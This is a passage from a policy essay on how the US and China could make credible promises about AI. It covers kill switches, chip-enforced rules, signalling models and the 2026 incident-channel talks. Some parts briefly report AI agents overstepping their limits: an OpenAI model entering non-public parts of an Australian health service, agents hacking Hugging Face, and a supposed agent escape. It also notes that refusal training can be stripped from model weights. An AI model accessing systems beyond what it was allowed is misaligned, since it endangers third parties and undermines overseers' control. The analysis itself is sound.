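### Penalties without a judge

An automatic penalty removes the host country from the arrangement. In Patell and Guest's simplest example, a switch cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect a first strike by the data centres' owner. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 UN resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

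Any government would hesitate to accept such a switch, because an adversary that could forge the evidence of an attack could disable the data centres whenever it liked. An override would protect against false alarms, but a dominant state might use it to escape the penalty. The owner could also train new AI systems that the switch did not cover.

For a safety research claim, the trigger is a bigger problem. Sensors might detect a missile launch, but they could not detect that a government had used an interpretability tool to make a cyberweapon more reliable, or that a company had used one to speed up its next model. The parties would have to define the forbidden act much more narrowly than "turning results to advantage", and the narrower the definition, the more ways the sender would have to gain an advantage without incurring the penalty.

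### Taking the option away

The strongest device, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make the promise impossible to break. A sender might guarantee that its AI systems lack certain dangerous abilities, or that they would refuse to use them even on their owner's orders. A developer could start by writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the document that sets out how its models should behave. That would be a mild signal of intent, and it would become a guarantee only if the models always followed the document.

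Developers cannot currently make a model refuse requests reliably. Anyone who holds the model's weights can also easily remove much of its refusal training, so the rival would need proof that nobody had altered the model since it was tested. The rival would also need proof that no other powerful model existed.

Even an incorruptible model might not be enough, because it could help invent a material or a sensor that its owner then built into a weapon without the model's help. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this might rule out much useful science. The model might also help design its successor, and that successor and every later model would need the same guarantee.

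Patell and Guest warn that locking a model's aims in place would itself be dangerous. Safety researchers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this guarantee would have to remove that ability, making the original goals permanent even if they were chosen unwisely. To prove its good faith, a safety programme would have to give up one of the main protections it is supposed to develop.

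A similar idea for weapons is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an attack on its owner. It would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up a large share of the arsenal and neither side could make them register a false attack or miss a real one. A simpler limit would disable a missile when it enters a rival's airspace, which requires detecting only the missile's location.

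### Rules that no state can change alone

Aarne and Petrie propose that each AI chip carry a secure processor that enforces an agreed set of rules and accepts new rules only if all or most of the participating states have signed them. A new government could not cancel the promise on its first day, which would help with the type shift problem. A country that could make its own chips might still leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the processor, but the other states would have time to react.

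Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that such chips might support. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader keep its lead but bars it from threatening others, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee limits the lead itself, by capping AI development, sharing access to the best models, or giving each bloc the power to switch off much of the others' AI computing. Leaders would prefer to offer the first. But they observe that a state which accepted a sovereignty guarantee might later face some unforeseen technology from a position of great weakness, so it has reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has leverage.

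This seems the better approach for a safety research claim as well. An honest sender says it isn't seeking a lead in capabilities, so it should give up relatively little by accepting a limit on its lead. The limit also reduces *V*, the prize that every penalty has to match. If a verified cap on compute brought *V* down from 100 to 30, a pledge too small to bind a dominant state might bind this sender. The credibility of its promise about future conduct would then depend partly on the evidence that it has no hidden capability research.

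Under shared rules, a state that secretly broke the protections on its chips could free itself while its rivals remained bound, and then block any change to the rules by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie think agreements that only verify conduct could therefore be more stable, since everyone can drop the limits as soon as they catch a cheat. In their simple model, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement if winning the race is worth about one and a half times as much as the present balance of power and cheating first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. The model leaves out a great deal, and a government that valued dominance much more highly would need a stronger reason to stay.

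### A rival that is not sure

The game assumes that dominance is coming and that everyone knows it. Patell and Guest concede that a credible promise is very difficult to make under those conditions, but they argue that real governments are much less certain. A rival may doubt that AI can produce dominance, that this sender will achieve it, or that the sender would want to use it.

A rival that will fight if it sees more than a 10% chance of losing everything to the sender needs to be 90% confident in the sender's restraint if it is sure that the sender will become dominant. It needs less confidence if it doubts this. If it puts the chance that dominance is possible at 30%, and the chance that the sender would then achieve it at 50%, it sees a 15% chance that the sender will become dominant. It could then believe that the sender is up to two-thirds likely to abuse its power and still prefer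 not to fight. The sender might also need to reassure the rival only for a while, if the rival expects to catch up.

There are good reasons for this uncertainty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Fearon expects that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. But it adds that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

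Patell and Guest's reply is more convincing about war than about racing. A rival can think an attack far too dangerous and still race to build the same technology, as the frightened state in the earlier example would at 85% confidence. The rival's uncertainty about whether dominance is possible may also not last. If better models raised its estimate from 30% to 80%, it would tolerate only a 25% chance that the sender would abuse that dominance.

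### What the rival can do

The rival can make a sender's signals more informative by maintaining some opposition even when the sender appears cooperative. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that practises limited containment, short of war, against a rising one. A hostile rising state then has less reason to fake cooperation, because it will meet some opposition whatever it does.

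In the running example, a signal that cost the deceiver 40 did not deter it, because it stood to gain 50. Suppose the rival hedges by keeping up some research and some export controls even after it sees the signal, and this reduces the value of being believed from 50 to 35 for the deceiver and from 30 to 25 for the honest sender. The deceiver would now lose 5 by sending the signal, while the honest sender, whose cost is 10, would still gain 15. If the rival hedged too much, the honest sender would have no reason to signal either.

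Yoder also describes the opposite approach, in which the declining state withdraws from one region and watches how the rising state uses its new freedom. In the AI case, the rival might lift a minor restriction on chips and see whether the sender's conduct changes. This would be informative only if the sender believed the restriction was gone for good, and the rival would have to be able to tolerate the result.

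Hedging works only while the rival can still impose costs. Schram and Yoder argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that the ability to inflict moderate harm, which many policymakers consider destabilising, can help a rising state make credible assurances. A sender that wants its rival's trust might therefore benefit from leaving the rival some means of hurting it, such as chips within the rival's reach or a shared power to switch off computing. The sender would have to do this before it became strong enough to take those means back.

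## Would the rival read the signal as it was meant?

The examples so far mostly assume that the rival notices a signal and judges correctly how often honest senders and deceivers would send it. Governments miss signals and misjudge who would send them, so a signal that separates honest senders from deceivers in theory can fail in practice.

### Signals that nobody receives

A message may not reach anyone who can act on it. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

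Signals about AI also often need an expert reader. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the American and Chinese governments, meaning that the people who can evaluate AI models are not the people with power. Most of the American government's expertise in testing frontier models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot stop a release. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China has no evaluator with clear authority. If one government sent the other a log of its chip use, the engineers who understood it might never brief anyone who sets policy.

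Suppose 80% of honest senders and 10% of deceivers would send a signal, but the rival notices only half the signals sent. A rival that knows this and sees nothing should lower its confidence in the sender from 30% to 21%. A rival that wrongly assumes it would have noticed any signal lowers its confidence to 9%. If it missed an honest sender's signal, it would treat that sender as if it had refused to send one, despite what the sender gave up to send it.

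### Two readers of the same evidence

People with motivated reasoning give more weight to evidence that fits what they already want or expect to believe. A suspicious official who reasons well, by contrast, starts with low confidence but still changes their mind when the evidence is good.

Suppose several officials are each 30% confident that the sender is honest. They learn one reassuring fact, which is eight times as likely if the sender is honest, and one alarming fact, which is eight times as likely if the sender is deceptive. For a fair reader, the two facts cancel out and confidence stays at 30%. A hawk might give the alarming fact its full weight but treat the reassuring one as only about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as likely from an honest sender, and so fall to 13% confidence. A dove who discounts the alarming fact in the same way ends up at 55%.

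To overcome this bias and move the hawk as far as the reassuring fact would move a fair reader, a signal would have to be 64 times as likely to come from an honest sender as from a dishonest one. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game suggests that something like this bias occurs even among students playing for a dollar, since the players who defected out of caution also learned less from a cooperative gesture. A joint count of chips might work better than a larger sacrifice because it leaves less to interpretation.

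A hawk may also accept that a gesture was costly and draw the wrong lesson from it. If China capped its compute while American export controls were in force, an official in Washington could take the cap as proof that the controls were working and ask for tighter ones. Beijing would then have less reason to make another gesture.

### What is the gesture about?

Even a fair reader may not know which of the sender's aims a gesture reflects. Yoder compares this to solving an equation with two unknowns. The receiver doesn't know whether the sender's goals conflict with its own on the issues it cares about most, or how much the sender cares about each issue. For example, China's push for control of the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States has little reason to worry if China wants the resources, but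 a lot if it wants to control shipping.

Deceivers can exploit this, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it told the Allies that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Honest states can also suffer from it. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the United States than to Britain. Once these were settled in the United States' favour, the two countries' goals turned out to be largely compatible.

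Yoder contrasts this with bargaining between known adversaries, who gain by being honest about their priorities. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more believable. A state that wants to seem harmless has no such incentive, because it would rather have its hostile acts blamed on something the rival doesn't care about.

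A compute cap has the same weakness, because a rival can explain it in several ways that have nothing to do with safety.

| Why the sender might cap its compute | What would tell against this explanation |
|---|---|
| It wants to limit capability research | The idle chips turn up in capability research elsewhere |
| It is short of electricity | It has spare power next to the idle chips |
| Export controls have cut its supply of chips | It keeps the cap after it gets more chips |
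| It wants something in return, such as lower tariffs | It keeps the cap after the rival refuses |

US export controls make it harder for China to reassure the United States by limiting its own use of chips. A promise to use no more than 20,000 chips is a real sacrifice for a laboratory that could have 100,000, but not for one that can only get 20,000. To send a convincing signal, a Chinese laboratory would have to cap its use well below what it could obtain under the controls and show inspectors the chips it was leaving idle.

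An analyst in Beijing who saw American companies build data centres more slowly could reasonably attribute this to local opposition rather than deliberate restraint. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because communities object to the electricity costs, water use and noise.

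### What a law at home can tell a rival abroad

Rivals also watch how a government behaves at home. Between 1985 and 1987, before his large arms cuts, Gorbachev freed dissidents from internal exile, made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate and allowed more open debate. Western governments trusted Soviet intentions more as a result. Illiberal domestic policies can also have this effect. In 1958 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, suppressed the country's communists, and American officials who had recently likened him to Hitler began repairing relations.

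Domestic policies have an advantage over arms cuts as signals when trust is very low. In Kydd's game, a benign player risks only a small gesture because the other side may exploit it. A foreign rival's actions barely change what a government gains or loses from a land reform or a new press law.

The payoffs used earlier for Kydd's game show how much this helps. With trust of 0.1, a gesture had to be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 points. Suppose instead that each side can pass a domestic law that a benign government wants for its own sake and a hostile one dislikes. A hostile government that passed it anyway could win a benign rival's trust and exploit it for 2 points in the final round. With trust of 0.1, that gain averages 0.2 points, so the hostile government will refuse any law it dislikes by more than that. A benign government will pass the law however sweeping it is, so the gesture no longer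 has an upper limit, and two frightened governments would not need luck to get its size right.

A law can signal peaceful aims abroad only if the governments that want it also tend to have those aims. Many AI laws don't meet that condition. A government could want to protect children from chatbots and still want to dominate its rivals, so passing such a law would be safe but would reveal almost nothing about its aims abroad. A legal limit on capability research would reveal much more, but how much the government gives up depends heavily on whether the rival slows down too, so it would again have to fear being exploited.

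Rules that force AI companies to open their internal work to auditors and protect employees who report violations may be a reasonable compromise. The burden they impose is about the same whatever the rival does, and they make it harder to hide a capability programme inside a company. They would provide little evidence about a government's own laboratories.

The existing AI rules in the United States and China are weak evidence of either government's aims abroad. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give security agencies up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release. According to Asia Society, participation is voluntary and the classified tests focus on hacking abilities. A government looking for new cyberweapons would want the same early access. China's mandatory model testing is stricter, but a government worried mainly about dissent would also insist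 on it.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, the first since a meeting in Geneva two years earlier. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready.

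On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were kept out of the talks. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that both governments said afterwards they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a round of the dialogue in November.

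China and the United States described the same forum differently. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said it would cover AI's risks and benefits. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said both leaders had chosen the term, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had already said the first session took place within the two countries' trade consultations.

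Holding safety talks inside trade talks creates the ambiguity that Yoder describes. If China offers to share its testing methods in the same week that it asks for lower tariffs, American officials can't tell whether it is worried about AI or trading the methods for market access. Asia Society observes that where each government houses the dialogue signals how it sees the problem.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI. It also said that Trump had discussed superintelligence with Xi but had not gone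 into a definition. One aggregator's report is weak evidence for such an important agreement, and guardrails can reassure a rival only if it knows what they are.

It is also unclear what happened to the November round, or whether the leaders' conversation was meant to replace it. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the round, according to EconoTimes.

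### Restraint and race rhetoric

Officials in both capitals heard conflicting messages from the United States throughout the year, often from the same person. In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he told an event hosted by Breitbart, a right-wing news outlet, that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". Less than two weeks later he called for "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*).

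Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Amodei's essay, published that same month, called for a slowdown but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

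These statements can undo the effect of a company's restraint. Suppose a company makes a gesture that 80% of honest senders and 40% of deceivers would make, which raises Beijing's confidence in the American side from 30% to 46%. An official then gives a speech about winning the race. If Beijing thinks 40% of honest governments and 80% of deceptive ones would give such a speech, its confidence drops back to 30%. But if it thinks nearly every American politician talks this way to voters, so that 80% of honest governments and 90% of deceptive ones would give the speech, its confidence falls only to 43%.

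A sophisticated reader in Beijing would therefore ask who the audience was. Bessent made his harshest remark to a partisan news outlet and his most conciliatory speech, in November, to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Both were cheap talk, so a reader who discounts one should probably discount the other.

Actions are harder to dismiss than words. The United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was unresolved when the meeting ended. A company can't offset these restrictions with its own restraint, because it doesn't decide who may buy the chips.

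### How each side reads the other

Not all Chinese analysts dismiss American concern about AI safety as a trick. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats it as largely sincere. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) cites a call for urgent action by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and similar statements by the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai as an encouraging sign that the two countries are converging.

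Xiao criticizes Washington as inconsistent because it wants to discuss shared risks but increasingly treats China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and keeps adding sanctions and export controls. Xiao also faults Beijing for requesting substantive technical talks without saying publicly what it wants from them, which lets the Americans set much of the agenda. The article recommended avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but Washington did the opposite in November.

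Xiao was writing in English in support of the dialogue, and Chinese officials have been harsher. The commerce ministry called proposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies double standards and "AI hegemonism". George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees a "zero sum" American mindset as the main problem. According to Xiao, a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A developer's reputation for safety at home evidently doesn't protect it from suspicion abroad.

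Meanwhile, American officials were judging China by its companies' conduct. On 8 September three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. An official who believes that Beijing tolerates theft will probably also doubt its safety promises, even though the dispute was not about whether China takes safety seriously.

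Xi's words could support that doubt. In a speech in Shanghai in July, he urged countries to make AI "secure and controllable" and always keep it under human control. A sympathetic reader would see this as the goal of safety research, but a hostile one could take it to mean control by the Communist Party, or recall Hendrycks and colleagues' point that a controllable system is also more usable.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials see safety talks as a source of insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too. When an American scientist next asks how a Chinese laboratory tests its models, they may wonder whether the question is about safety or intelligence gathering, even if the United States means to reassure them.

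### The incident channel as a signal

The rival can see that a government has agreed to the incident channel, but agreeing fails the other two tests for a signal. A deceiver gives up almost nothing by joining, and the agreement doesn't restrict either side's research.

Using the channel would be a costlier signal, because a government that reported the escape of one of its AI agents would reveal that it had an agent capable of escaping. An honest government would also dislike this, since the report might help its rival, but a deceptive one would be revealing work it was trying to hide.

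Honest use is harder to observe because the rival sees the reports but not the unreported incidents. Suppose an honest government would report 90% of its serious incidents and a deceiver only 30%. A rival that learned of four incidents from its own sources, and found that the other side had reported all four, could raise its confidence that the other side was honest from 30% to 97%. But a clever deceiver would report the incidents that were likely to leak anyway and conceal the rest, so full reporting of those four would not be evidence of honesty.

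The governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what either side must report, or what should happen after an alert. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, an open model from Z.ai reportedly helped to contain them. Neither case was an attack on China, so it is unclear whether Washington would have had to report them. If the rule is vague, a government that stays silent in good faith can still look to its rival as if it is hiding something.

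Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing from the plan. This is a further gap because companies would usually discover an incident first, and a government cannot send a prompt warning about an incident its companies have not reported to it.

The channel looks much more useful for preventing misreadings than for showing good intentions. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the United States had attacked it. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, argues that the channel doesn't require strategic trust, as long as the two sides accept that both are vulnerable. The channel could also help clear up the private mistakes that threaten a sequence of gestures.

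A message saying only that the break-in was an accident would do little to convince the rival, because an attacker would say the same. A message that also explained how to find the agent and shut it down would be much more convincing, because an attacker who sent it would wreck its own operation. The two governments could agree in advance that every alert must include whatever the sender knows about stopping the system. They could also rehearse with invented incidents, as American and Soviet scientists tried out their measuring equipment on announced nuclear tests, so that the office receiving the first real alert knows what to do with it.
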